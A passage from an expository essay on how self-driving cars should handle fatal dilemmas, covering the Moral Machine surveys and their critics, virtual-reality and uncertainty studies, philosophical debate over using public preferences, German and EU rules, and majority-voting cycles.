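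The correlations help to show that the answers weren't just random clicks, which would not correlate with the World Bank's figures on the rule of law. Countries culturally closer to the United States also gave answers more similar to Americans' answers, with a correlation of 0.49 across 72 countries. Geography doesn't seem to explain this, because the relationship remained when the researchers took account of physical distance. However, cultural and physical distance together explained only about 18 per cent of the variation among 65 countries.

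The correlations can't show why countries differ, and Awad and colleagues don't claim to know. Rich countries tend to have stronger institutions and more individualistic cultures, so it is hard to tell whether wealth, institutions or culture matters, or whether something else causes all three. The link with inequality may come partly from the sample. The researchers point out that wealthier people may be overrepresented among players in unequal countries, and such players might favour executives over homeless people.

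Patterns between countries also don't necessarily hold between people. For example, the table doesn't show that a rich Brazilian cares more about status than a poor one. In the analysis of individual players, income had little effect on any of the nine preferences.

### Three trolley cases in 42 countries

The Moral Machine's website also had a "Classic" mode, which replaced the car with an empty railway wagon rolling towards five people. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports the answers visitors gave between June 2017 and March 2019. The study included only people who answered all three of the mode's cases, in countries with at least 200 such people.

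The cases closely follow three of Thomson's. *Switch* is her bystander case, *Loop* is the version in which the side track leads back towards the five, and *Footbridge* is her *Fat Man*.

| Case | Average share who would sacrifice one person |
|---|---|
| Switch | 81% |
| Loop | 72% |
| Footbridge | 51% |

The order was the same in all 42 countries. Awad and colleagues think this consistency probably comes from basic features of human thinking, not from cultural norms. The nine-point drop from *Switch* to *Loop* is small, which fits Thomson's view that a few extra yards of track hardly matter.

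In *Footbridge*, about half of the participants in the average country chose to push the man, although everybody Thomson asked had said that pushing him was impermissible. The researchers cite other work showing that people have become more accepting of this sacrifice over recent decades, with support of 45 to 60 per cent among those born after 1990. Three quarters of the participants who described themselves were under 32, which may explain part of the difference. Three quarters were also men, and 73 per cent had been to college. Thomson asked what was morally permissible, while the website asked what the man who could push him should do. This makes the contrast more striking, since people usually think that whatever someone should do is also permissible.

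The share of people who accepted each sacrifice varied much more between countries. Chinese and Japanese participants were much less willing to sacrifice one person than Americans were, as earlier studies had found. But acceptance in the United States was among the highest in the West, and acceptance in China and Japan was among the lowest in the East. Studies that compared only these countries may therefore have exaggerated the difference between East and West.

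The researchers' main explanation for the variation is *relational mobility*, meaning how easily people in a society can form new relationships. In experiments in Western countries, people trusted someone less if that person endorsed sacrificing one person to save five. Endorsing the sacrifice may therefore be riskier where friends are hard to replace. Across the 23 countries with data, relational mobility correlated with willingness to sacrifice at 0.67 for *Switch*, 0.56 for *Loop* and 0.64 for *Footbridge*. These links remained after the researchers controlled for individualism, national income and religiosity.

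Asian countries account for most of this relationship. The correlation for *Switch* among Asian countries alone was 0.95, but there were so few of them that the confidence interval ran from 0.59 to 0.99. The explanation also assumes that endorsing a sacrifice damages a person's reputation in societies with low relational mobility, an assumption the Western experiments did not test. Rahwan, one of the researchers, said in a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that it was still too early to draw a clear causal link.

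## Do these answers show what people really want?

The Moral Machine game offered only two choices, so a player who thought that a car should ignore gender could not say so. Bigman and Gray (2020) argue in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that this design produced the apparent preference for saving women before men and rich people before poor ones.

### A third option

The two psychologists recruited about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched each country's population by age, gender and ethnicity. They excluded 647 who failed attention checks and split the remaining 2,352 at random into two groups. Everyone answered eight questions, each about a single feature. One group had to choose which side to kill, for example children or elderly people, while the other could also choose to treat both sides equally.

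When the only options were to save men or to save women, 87.7 per cent chose to save women. When a third option allowed equal treatment, 97.9 per cent chose it. Equal treatment was the most common answer for every feature except the number of people at risk.

The figure of 87.7 per cent is surprisingly high. It corresponds to an effect of about 0.75, while the Moral Machine's effects for gender ranged from about 0 to 0.3 across countries. This is probably because Bigman and Gray's question mentioned only gender. A Moral Machine player who barely cared about gender could decide by the crossing signal instead, but in Bigman and Gray's question even a slight preference was enough to decide the answer. A two-option question about one feature can therefore show which option people prefer without measuring how strongly they prefer it.

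Participants might have liked the third option only because it didn't mention killing. In a second study, with 843 Americans, the third option was therefore that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8 per cent) and status (84.7 per cent), but 53.1 per cent preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

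In the third study, 993 Americans chose whether to allow on the road a car that used only structural features or one that also used personal features. Of these, 89.9 per cent chose the structural car. However, they had to accept or reject the personal features as a bundle. Someone who wanted to save children first but hated the idea of judging people by status would probably have picked the structural car. In the second study, nearly 39 per cent did not choose to ignore age, so some of the 89.9 per cent may well have wanted age to count.

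Bigman and Gray also consider a hypothetical version of the Moral Machine that made people choose between black and white victims. The results might have shown a racial bias, but this would not mean that people want to share the road with cars that discriminate by race. Their argument is about what forced choices measure, not whether discriminatory preferences should count.

### The Moral Machine team's reply

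In a reply in the same issue of *Nature*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues object that "treat equally" sounds attractive because it leaves out the deaths. They argue that the option could be described just as accurately as having the car kill children and elderly people indiscriminately. They point out that the blunter wording in the second study reduced support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Wording may not explain the whole drop, because the second study used a younger, less representative sample from Mechanical Turk.

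They also argue that players who considered age irrelevant could have ignored it and decided by something else, and that the effect of age would have been zero if everybody had done so. That is true, but the worldwide effect of 0.49 is possible even if about half the players ignored age. An even larger share could have ignored gender.

The reply's best evidence comes from website data that the team had not previously published. After 13 decisions, players could open a page with nine sliders, one for each feature. The age slider, for example, had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and players could put it in the middle to ask for equal treatment. The team analysed the final slider positions of 585,531 players, more than 99 per cent of those who saw the page.

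The slider answers confirmed strong preferences for saving humans, larger groups, the young and people who crossed legally. For gender, fitness, passengers and swerving, where the original effects were weak, the most common position was equal treatment. Social status was the exception, because players had favoured people of higher status in the dilemmas but most often chose equal treatment on the slider. Awad and colleagues suggest that the dilemmas exposed a bias that players would not want a car to act on.

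The sliders avoided Bigman and Gray's loaded wording but had another bias, because each started at an estimate of the player's preference based on the decisions that player had just made. Only 190,862 players, about a third of the total, moved the slider for at least one feature. The pattern was similar among players who moved a given slider, but the starting point could still have influenced how far they moved it. The result for status is more convincing than the results for age and number because it went against the starting positions.

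### Ignoring a feature still leaves a choice

When a crash is unavoidable, a car that ignores gender still needs a rule for choosing whom to hit. *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) therefore distinguishes this rule from *impartiality*, which means keeping certain facts out of the decision. If a woman is in the car's path and a man is beside it, staying on course kills the woman. This is impartial if the car would also have stayed on course for a man, but it doesn't give the two people an equal chance of surviving.

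Paulo and colleagues asked 102 people about three dilemmas: a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, and a man or a woman. Each dilemma appeared three times, each time with a different impartial option. The car could stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim from one crash to the next. Participants chose staying on course 76 per cent of the time it was offered, choosing at random 67 per cent and alternating 61 per cent.

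Some participants may have chosen to stay on course because they disliked swerving, not because they valued impartiality. Always staying on course can also give terrible results. Paulo and colleagues imagine a car that is about to hit a mother and her child but could swerve to save either one. Staying on course would be impartial but would kill both. In that case, they suggest first ruling out that option and then choosing at random which one to save.

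The feature mattered more than the rule. The table compares their results with Bigman and Gray's second study and the Moral Machine's sliders.

| Feature | Would ignore it: Bigman and Gray | Would ignore it: Paulo and colleagues | Most common slider position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 92.6% | 89.5% | Equal treatment |
| Fitness | 88.8% | Not asked | Equal treatment |
| Status | 84.7% | 73.5% | Equal treatment |
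| Age | 61.1% | 41.2% | Favours the young |
| Lawfulness | At most 46.9% | Not asked | Favours the lawful |

All the methods suggest that people mostly don't want a car to consider gender, fitness or status. The Moral Machine's forced choices gave a misleading picture of what people want for status. The main disagreement is about age, and Bigman and Gray overstate their case when they say that people overwhelmingly want cars to ignore it.

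### Averages and majorities

Even if everybody answers sincerely, an average effect doesn't show what most people want. The Moral Machine is a *conjoint experiment*, a survey in which people choose between options that differ in several features at once. Political scientists use the same method to study how voters choose candidates, and often interpret the results as majority preferences. *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) shows that the average marginal component effect (AMCE) can indicate the opposite of what the majority prefers, even when every respondent is rational. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) attributes this to the AMCE averaging over both the direction and the intensity of people's preferences.

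For example, suppose five people judge the same ten dilemmas, each a choice between sparing a group of women and sparing a group of men. In four dilemmas only the women are crossing legally, in another four only the men are, and in the last two both groups are. Three of the people care mainly about the signal. They spare whichever group is crossing legally, and if both are, they spare the men. The other two always spare the women.

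| | Women spared | Men spared | Effect of being female |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 | −0.2 |
| Each of the two | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | +1.0 |
| All five together | 32 of 50 | 18 of 50 | +0.28 |

The average effect of 0.28 favours women, but three of the five people would spare the men if the groups differed only in gender. A designer who gave women extra weight because of that average would go against the majority.

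There is a limit to how misleading the average can be. One person's effect can't be higher than 1, and it is zero or below for anyone who doesn't lean towards the group in question. If everyone judges the same number of dilemmas and a share $s$ of them lean towards the group, then

$$\text{AMCE} \le s \times 1 + (1-s) \times 0 = s$$

On these assumptions, the worldwide effect of 0.49 for age means that at least 49 per cent of players leaned towards the young, just short of a guaranteed majority. An effect of 0.1 would guarantee only 10 per cent. The real shares are probably much higher. Answers on the age sliders, which recorded each player's view separately, clearly favoured the young.

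A weak average effect can also hide a preference that only some respondents hold. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which immigrants' country of origin seemed to make little difference on average, although highly ethnocentric respondents did prefer some countries to others. The Moral Machine's weak effect for staying on course could hide a similar split, but the most common slider position was the middle, which suggests that it doesn't.

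The AMCE still correctly describes how often players spare a group across many dilemmas and, unlike a simple vote, reflects how much they care. But to claim that most people want something, researchers need to count how many people prefer it rather than how many choices favour it.

### Behind a virtual wheel

People might not do what they say is right. *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* divides the research into studies of moral judgements and studies of moral actions, and puts the Moral Machine in the first group. Researchers can't stage fatal crashes, so some have used virtual reality to study actions.

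In trolley cases, what people say they would do can differ greatly from what they do in virtual reality. Pucci and Gagliardi (2025), in *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, review 29 papers, including an experiment on Thomson's footbridge case with 40 people. Half of them read a description; 20 per cent of this group thought pushing the man was acceptable, and 10 per cent said they would do it. The other half stood on a virtual footbridge and had ten seconds to decide, and 70 per cent pushed him. A repeat with 62 people gave similar results.

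Driving dilemmas seem to be different. In *How does the method change what we measure?*, Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) had 85 people, mostly from a German university, choose which of two obstacles to spare. The obstacles were animals or people of different ages and genders. About half the participants wore a headset and had roughly four seconds for each decision, while the others used an ordinary screen with no time limit. Everyone judged 20 dilemmas in a realistic scene and 20 as text. In a second study, the researchers gave 93 people headsets and varied the time they had to decide.

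Across all conditions, participants saved children about 90 per cent of the time, elderly people about 10 per cent and females about 60 per cent. Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that text and virtual reality measure much the same thing. They suggest that driving dilemmas differ from the classic cases because people mostly have to compare victims, not choose between a moral rule and a better outcome. However, the comparison between headset and screen was too imprecise to rule out a difference in how much age mattered. In the second study, participants also valued elderly people more in the realistic scenes than in text, perhaps because some participants found the elderly figures hard to tell apart from younger adults.

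Agreement between the two formats doesn't resolve Bigman and Gray's objection either, because both formats made participants choose between two victims. The headset made the choice more vivid, but participants still couldn't choose to treat people equally.

The earlier study *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a simple formula could predict such choices. According to Pucci and Gagliardi, 105 people drove towards pairs of objects, animals and humans. A model that gave each kind of obstacle a single fixed value predicted their decisions well, though participants were less consistent when they had less time. Such a formula would be easy to program, but predicting forced choices well doesn't show that people want cars to use it.

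The results on self-sacrifice vary widely. In one study in Pucci and Gagliardi's review, 70 per cent of the 189 participants were willing to sacrifice themselves when five to seven pedestrians were at risk. In another, with only 15 participants, nobody did. People in virtual reality know they won't really die, so neither result shows what they would do if their lives were at stake.

Actions can also be a worse guide to preferences than words. In another study, 32 drivers had two seconds to react in poor visibility. More than a third drove into five pedestrians even when they could have steered to an empty side. They can't have wanted that outcome, so a car that copied their behaviour would repeat their mistakes.

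### When the outcome is uncertain

In most of these studies, participants knew who would die. In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019) ran two experiments, with 1,638 people, in which the outcome was often uncertain. In the first, a car could either brake hard in its lane or swerve. Either action might hit somebody, and participants knew the probability only in some cases.

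Participants' choices changed considerably with the probabilities when they knew them, but varied less when they didn't. Mobility Lab describes the case as a choice between a pedestrian on a crossing and a bystander on the pavement, and reports that about 70 per cent favoured staying in the lane when the risk to the bystander was unknown. Meder and colleagues conclude that people see staying and braking as a reasonable default, even when it does not minimise the expected harm.

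Suppose the car has a 60 per cent chance of killing the pedestrian if it stays on course, and no estimate of the risk to the bystander if it swerves. Software that treated the unknown risk as 50 per cent would swerve, and many people would probably object.

Moral Machine players had almost no preference for staying on course. Uncertainty may explain part of the difference, but so may the working brakes or the bystander being off the road. Real cars usually have brakes and can rarely predict exactly what will happen, so the Moral Machine probably understates how often people would want a car to stay in its lane.

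In the second experiment, participants judged the car's action after learning that it had hit somebody. The bad outcome affected their opinion of swerving more than their opinion of staying on course. A manufacturer whose car swerved could therefore face harsher criticism after a crash than one would expect from surveys taken beforehand, even if swerving had been the better choice given the risks.

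### Would people give the same answer again?

Software may stay in use for years, so it matters whether the preferences behind it last. The most direct test would be to give the same people the same dilemmas months apart. Comparing one person's answers in two formats is a weaker test, because a difference could come from the format. It can still show how easily answers change.

In an experiment that Pucci and Gagliardi review, 40 people judged trolley dilemmas both as text and in virtual reality. On average they sacrificed one person to save several in 95 per cent of the virtual dilemmas and 76 per cent of the written ones. The gap was larger among those who read the text first. Some of them called the sacrifice wrong in the written version, then made it in virtual reality. Those who started in virtual reality were more likely to stick to their choices when reading the text, so both format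 and order affected the answers.

People's answers can also depend on what they see others choose. Pucci and Gagliardi describe four studies of self-driving cars, each with 94 to 276 participants, in which people became more willing to minimise harm when they saw others choose to do so. Publishing a survey's results could therefore change the answers to the next one.

The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Sütfeld and colleagues found no clear difference between giving people about four seconds and giving them unlimited time. When they allowed only 1.2 to 1.6 seconds, age had less influence on people's choices, possibly because participants misidentified the victims or didn't have time to think. But in the experiment by Frank and colleagues, even a five-second limit seemed to affect choices. Their dilemma set one passenger against one pedestrian, and time pressure may affect people more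 when they have no strong preference.

Awad and colleagues leave open whether the competing methods measure one stable set of preferences or different parts of views that people haven't settled yet. The answer may differ between features such as gender and age. Across Bigman and Gray's two wordings and the study by Paulo and colleagues, the share who wanted the car to ignore gender ranged from 89.5 to 97.9 per cent, while the share who wanted it to ignore age ranged from 41.2 to 77.3 per cent. Both the samples and the questions differed, but a designer could rely far more safely on the answer about gender than on any single figure for age.

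## Should public opinion decide, and what does the law say?

Even if a survey perfectly measured whom people want a self-driving car to spare, lawmakers would still have to decide how much weight to give the result. Some philosophers think it should get very little. The few governments that have written rules for fatal dilemmas have departed from the survey results on at least one important point.

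### Reasons to listen to the public

Awad and colleagues argue that neither engineers nor ethicists should decide alone how self-driving cars handle fatal choices. Even if every ethicist agreed on a rule, citizens who disliked it could refuse to buy the cars or tolerate them on the road, which would keep the cars from saving lives.

This gives regulators a reason to find out what people will put up with, whether or not they have thought carefully about it. Dumouchel (2019), in *Philosophy and the Politics of Moral Machines*, describes the Moral Machine as a market survey about the acceptance of a dangerous technology, with very little to do with ethics. But the argument assumes that people would reject a car because of its moral rule, and the Korean buyers described earlier cared about accident risk and liability instead. Asking the question may even put people off, and Furey and Hill (2020),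 in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, regard the Moral Machine itself as an obstacle to self-driving cars.

Another argument for letting the public decide is that experts disagree. Philosophers have proposed half a dozen rules that conflict even in a case with four people, and a government that picked one would be favouring one school over the others. But disagreement among experts doesn't make everyone else reliable. If two doctors disagreed about a diagnosis, nobody would settle it by polling other patients. The comparison is imperfect because a moral rule, unlike a diagnosis, can't be confirmed by a later test.

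The best argument for letting the public decide is that pedestrians face the risk from these cars without having bought one or consented to it, so they can reasonably ask for a say in the rules the cars follow. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues think each political community should choose and rank its own ultimate ends, such as order, well-being, freedom and justice, and they judge political decisions by how well those decisions promote the chosen ends. On this view, a philosopher's theory has no special authority over how the car should choose. However, a community could rank its ends in a way that treats some members very badly, which is the critics' main worry.

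### Why a majority can be wrong

In *The Immoral Machine*, Harris (2019), the philosopher who devised the survival lottery, attacks the whole project of using public preferences to program self-driving cars. He takes its argument to have four steps and thinks it fails at every one. First, researchers find out what the public prefers. They then claim popular acceptance for those preferences and assure owners and manufacturers that the cars have the best solutions. Next, they treat the public's agreement as a moral licence. Finally, they take this as permission to program cars to spare or condemn people outside the vehicle.

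He is right about the third step, since a majority in favour of killing somebody doesn't make the killing permissible. It is less clear that the researchers took that step. Awad and colleagues write that the public's preferences should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of policy. They suggest that the three strongest preferences might be essential building blocks for machine ethics, but then make the weaker claim that these are topics policymakers should at least consider.

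Some preferences are also prejudiced. Jaques (2019), in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, points out that the United States Constitution protects minorities because majority preferences are an unreliable guide to what should be done. She objects in particular to the game's ranking of people by social value, which nobody can see or even calculate. A kind young doctor may save many lives, but if one of her patients became a new Hitler, the world would have been better off without her. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, reports that Bonnefon, one of the game's creators, said the team included social status to show the limits of using such experiments to inform policy. Players mostly rejected the preference based on status when they could ask for equal treatment. Better questions can therefore remove some prejudice from the results, but not prejudice that people sincerely hold.

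In *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, the philosopher Hubert Etienne argues that the whole approach is incompatible with a moral investigation and that using computational social choice is a great danger to democracies. Rigley (2022), summarising Etienne's paper, writes that the moral compasses the researchers recorded are fickle, contradictory and error-prone. Answers that change with the wording and format of the question are a poor basis for a law.

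Jaques thinks the game would mislead even careful players, because they judge only what one car should do on one occasion. She argues that "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy", and that people should judge a policy by the world it would create. She imagines a supermarket car park under a rule that spares children at the expense of the elderly. Children dart about knowing that the cars will avoid them, the cars veer wildly, and old people can no longer shop safely.

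The car park example is exaggerated. A self-driving car at parking speed can nearly always stop, and if fatal dilemmas are as rare as most estimates suggest, no one would give up shopping because of them. Her other example, in which cars swerve onto the pavement whenever that is the only way to avoid someone in the road, works better. Each swerve might look reasonable by itself, especially if it saved two people and killed one. But the rule would make pedestrians unsafe in the one place they are supposed to be safe, and would give them a reason to walk in the road instead. A survey that showed people only a single crash would not capture these effects.

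Policy can also include options that the game left out, such as guardrails, better crossings and clearer sightlines. Jaques suggests that the right rule for the remaining cases may involve chance, because deciding in advance who wins and who loses seems unfair.

### How a moral view differs from a taste

Surveys collect several kinds of preference, and it matters which kind a researcher adds up. The legal scholar Matthew Adler distinguishes them in *Aggregating Moral Preferences* (2016), a paper on how moral facts might depend on what people prefer. He says that only self-interested preferences show what is good for the person who holds them. A *moral preference* has to be impartial, so it must not depend on the person's own position.

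In one of his examples, one person prefers Renaissance painting and another prefers modern painting, and each explains that their preference fits the aesthetic values they grew up with. Both may be fully informed and perfectly rational, and neither has to convince the other. The philosopher Michael Smith thinks moral reasons are different. In his view, a fully rational person's desires are justified in a way that other people could also recognise, so fully informed and rational people would eventually agree.

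Adler doubts that rationality requires this. He imagines Sarah, who sets aside her own place in society and favours much higher income tax for the sake of equality, even if it substantially reduces overall well-being. She does so because equality fits the deepest values she and her parents have always held. Her reason is much like the art lover's, and Adler finds nothing incoherent in it. Her view is still moral because it is impartial, although other rational people may reject it.

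Survey questions about which car people would buy mostly reveal their interests, while questions about what a car should do are meant to reveal their moral views. The second kind don't fully succeed, because people still favoured whichever side they imagined being on. If a survey's participants mostly drive and seldom walk, drivers could outvote pedestrians when the answers are added up, and the result would be presented as a moral judgement.

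Adler then asks what would follow if moral facts really did consist in people's preferences. He counts only preferences that are rational, well informed and impartial, and lets people leave some options unranked. He also imposes conditions on how the preferences combine:

- If everyone prefers one option, it is morally better.
- If everyone ranks one option at least as high as another, it is at least as good.
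- Everyone counts equally.
- The comparison between two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Suppose there are more than two options and people might rank them in any way at all. Adler proves that only one method then produces a consistent moral ranking, which he calls the *Unanimity Rule*:

$$x \text{ is at least as good as } y \iff \text{everyone ranks } x \text{ at least as high as } y$$

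For example, suppose three people rank what the car should do at the crossing.

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Swerve | Choose at random | Stay |
| Ben | Swerve | Stay | Choose at random |
| Carla | Choose at random | Swerve | Stay |

All three prefer swerving to staying, so swerving is morally better than staying. Two of the three prefer swerving to choosing at random, but Carla's disagreement alone makes those options *incomparable*, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Staying and choosing at random are incomparable too.

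One impartial dissenter among millions of people would leave almost any question about the car unanswered. Adler thinks well-informed and impartial people would surely agree in some cases, such as whether torturing more babies is worse than torturing fewer. He thinks they are much less likely to agree when comparing a physical injury with a loss of liberty. Choosing between a child and two pensioners seems more like the second comparison.

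The result doesn't rule out voting on the car's behaviour. Adler treats the design of voting rules as a separate problem, because a community may have good reason to follow a vote whatever motivated the voters. A government could adopt the majority's rule because the procedure was fair, without claiming that the rule was morally best. It would then owe the minority an explanation of why the procedure was fair to them.

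Whether everyone's preferences should count equally depends on what role the preferences play. Adler gives people equal weight because he is considering a theory on which their preferences determine what is right. If the preferences were only evidence of what is right, he notes, some people might have special expertise and deserve more weight. Ethicists could then claim extra weight, but they would first have to agree on what is right.

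### Using public opinion without obeying it

One compromise is to treat surveys as information for policymakers. Awad and colleagues mostly take this position. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, a book chapter that defends the Moral Machine against some of its critics, also concludes that public preferences are important to consider. A minister who knows that voters will object to a rule can prepare an explanation or look for an alternative. This is sensible, but it leaves open when the minister should give way to voters.

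Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair go further in their 2025 book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, which Hölzer reviews. They want to combine public opinion with moral theory and human rights, using a method called *collective reflective equilibrium*. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane developed it from Rawls's idea that people should adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together. Researchers first "launder" the survey answers to reduce bias, for instance by offering an equal-treatment option. They then compare the laundered answers with moral theories that have survived decades of criticism. A policy has more support the better it fits both the answers and the theories.

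Under this method, the car should clearly ignore social status, because laundered preferences and nearly every moral theory count against using it. The method helps much less when preferences and theory conflict. Hölzer objects that Paulo and Kirchmair barely specify how to balance the two, and that their method risks merely adding opinion to theory, whereas Rawls used each to correct the other. If most people want the car to spare children and a principle of equal rights forbids it, somebody still has to decide which should take priority.

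Paulo and Kirchmair also call for broad public debate, in which philosophers would help to draft principles, explain their implications and criticise them. Jaques would like a game that is as entertaining as the Moral Machine but asks players about whole policies. Debate or a game of this kind might well change people's minds, as the veil of ignorance did in the experiment by Huang and others. Debate might not produce agreement, but it would answer the complaint that the public has never thought about the question.

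Hölzer adds that the questions should match what cars can do. Current systems can't reliably recognise age, gender or social status, and can't always tell how many people are in front of them. He also asks whether manufacturers would need a different version of the software for each country, given how much preferences vary.

### Germany's ethics commission

Germany wrote rules for these cases before it had a statute. In 2016 its transport minister appointed a 14-member commission that included a former constitutional judge, a Catholic bishop, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the heads of motoring and consumer organisations. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) produced 20 rules, and the government adopted an action plan to implement them in August 2017, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*.

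Rule 7 puts people before animals and property. The commission knew that following this rule could have bad results. A car that hit a road tanker to avoid injuring someone might cause an oil spill, and damage to a power grid could black out a whole region. The commission adopted the rule anyway because it thought engineers could build it and it would reduce harm in most cases.

In choices between people, Rule 9 strictly prohibits "any distinction based on personal features", such as age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. It also bans offsetting victims against one another, with a possible exception for general programming that reduces injuries. Finally, it forbids people who help create traffic risks from sacrificing people who do not.

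The ban on offsetting follows a 2006 judgment of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court on the Aviation Security Act, which would have let the military shoot down a hijacked passenger plane. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because this would treat them as mere instruments. The commission distinguished this from programming a car in advance, which it compared to compulsory vaccination. A vaccine may harm a few people, but it lowers everyone's risk, and nobody knows beforehand who will be harmed.

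The comparison with vaccination works only if the programming reduces every road user's risk equally, as the commission required. A rule of saving the larger group doesn't obviously do that. Someone who always walks alone will never be in the larger group, so a car that swerves to save groups can only put her in more danger than one that stays in its lane. The argument is more convincing for braking sooner, which helps everybody.

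The commission also could not agree on cases in which several people are already in danger and the car can save only some of them. It thought it reasonable to require the car to keep deaths to a minimum, but asked for further study.

The commission's principles don't settle the crossing case either. It discussed a similar one, in which a car on a hillside road meets several children at play and can avoid them only by driving over a cliff. The commission refused to require the person in the car to die for others. Yet the children seem to be uninvolved in the risks of traffic, so under rule 9 the car must not sacrifice them. In rule 8, the commission held that no one can program a decision between one human life and another in an ethically unquestionable way, but the manufacturer must still choose what the car will do.

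### From guidelines to law

In 2021 Germany turned part of this into law with its Autonomous Driving Act. The Act requires a car with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the car can't avoid endangering one person or another, the system must not weigh them by personal characteristics. The Act has no rule on whether the number of people at risk should matter. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, describes this as "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas. The term is fair, because the Act rules out some reasons for choosing a victim but doesn't otherwise say how to choose.

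Kirchmair notes that the European Union followed in August 2022 with a regulation on approving fully automated vehicles. The regulation similarly bans weighing personal characteristics, and it also requires that protecting people outside the vehicle have at least as high a priority as protecting those inside. Manufacturers therefore can't lawfully sell in the EU the passenger-first car that many survey participants said they would rather buy.

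Two years earlier, a group of 14 experts had instead advised the European Commission to handle dilemmas through principles for distributing risk (*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020). The car's behaviour in a crash would then follow from how it distributes risk at all times, with particular attention to vulnerable road users, much as in the Munich planner. Bonnefon also helped to create the Moral Machine, but the group does not ask governments to adopt the Moral Machine's results.

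Britain has set a general standard of safety instead of a rule for dilemmas. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must publish a statement of safety principles for deciding which vehicles to authorise. The principles must aim to make those vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall. Ministers must consult groups that represent road users, which gives the public an indirect say. But a car could meet the standard on average while shifting some of the remaining risk from passengers to cyclists. English courts have said little that would help a programmer. In 1884 they rejected necessity as a defence for two shipwrecked sailors who had killed a cabin boy for food. A court accepted this defence in 2000, in a case about separating conjoined twins, but Harris notes that it said the judgment set no precedent.

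In 2016, the US government issued voluntary guidance asking manufacturers to consider ethical conflicts and to develop their solutions openly, with input from drivers, passengers and vulnerable road users. It dropped the section on ethics when it replaced the guidance a year later. The federal safety agency's recent action against Waymo over school buses concerned an ordinary failure to obey traffic law. After a fatal crash in China, the government there told carmakers to stop using "smart driving" and "autonomous driving" in advertisements for driver assistance systems, Hölzer reports.

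### Where the rules and the surveys part

The German commission's rules agree with the public on some points and conflict with it on others.

| Commission's rule | What the surveys found |
|---|---|
| Humans before animals | Strong agreement |
| No distinction by gender or fitness | Agreement, once people can choose equal treatment |
| No distinction by age | Conflict in forced choices, mixed results otherwise |
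| No offsetting of victims | Conflict, since most people would save the larger group |
| No sacrifice of uninvolved people | Weak or varying preference for pedestrians |

The conflict over numbers may be smaller than it looks. Awad and colleagues read rule 9 as leaving open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many, and the commission did leave this open for cases where all of those people are already in danger. Paulo and Kirchmair cite Bigman and Gray for the finding that 81.6 per cent would save more lives and 17.9 per cent would treat both groups equally, but Hölzer thinks the book has swapped the figures, at least for the second of Bigman and Gray's studies. Even if he is right, the Moral Machine's sliders showed a strong preference for saving more people.

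The conflict over children is harder to dismiss. Awad and colleagues warn that governments that give children no special status will have to justify this, and will face a strong backlash the first time a self-driving car sacrifices a child. The commission's justification is that every person has the same dignity, and Jaques would add that old people have as much right as anyone to use the street.

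There is a reasonable reply for age that doesn't apply to gender or status. Everybody who grows old was once young, so if a rule protected the young at the expense of the old, each person could be protected early in life and exposed later, and would probably live longer on average. A rule that favoured women would never compensate men in this way. However, people who are already old when the rule begins would be exposed without ever having been protected. The reply also relies on the assumption that a long future matters most, which would favour a healthy pensioner over a dying one.

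Public opinion on whether age should matter is also too unsettled to overrule a principle of equal treatment, since the wording of the question could decide the result of a referendum.

A car that ignores age may still put children at greater risk. Hölzer points out that children are harder for sensors to detect because they are small, and that engineers need training data with labels for different groups of people to correct this. Rule 9 would be self-defeating if it prevented them from using such labels. If it applies only to the choice between victims, regulators can still protect children without making the car hit someone older. They can require separate tests of how well the car detects children and make it slow down near schools.

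## How can millions of judgements be combined into one rule?

A government that wanted public opinion to guide self-driving cars would still have to turn many conflicting opinions into one rule. A vote can fail to do this even with three voters and three options.

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swerve | Choose at random | Stay |
| 2 | Choose at random | Stay | Swerve |
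| 3 | Stay | Swerve | Choose at random |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer swerving to choosing at random, voters 1 and 2 prefer choosing at random to staying, and voters 2 and 3 prefer staying to swerving. Whichever option the car takes, two of the three voters would prefer another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) traces this kind of *majority cycle* to the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785. Voting on two options and then putting the winner against the third would produce a result, but the third option would always win, so whoever set the order would decide what the car does.

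### Arrow's theorem

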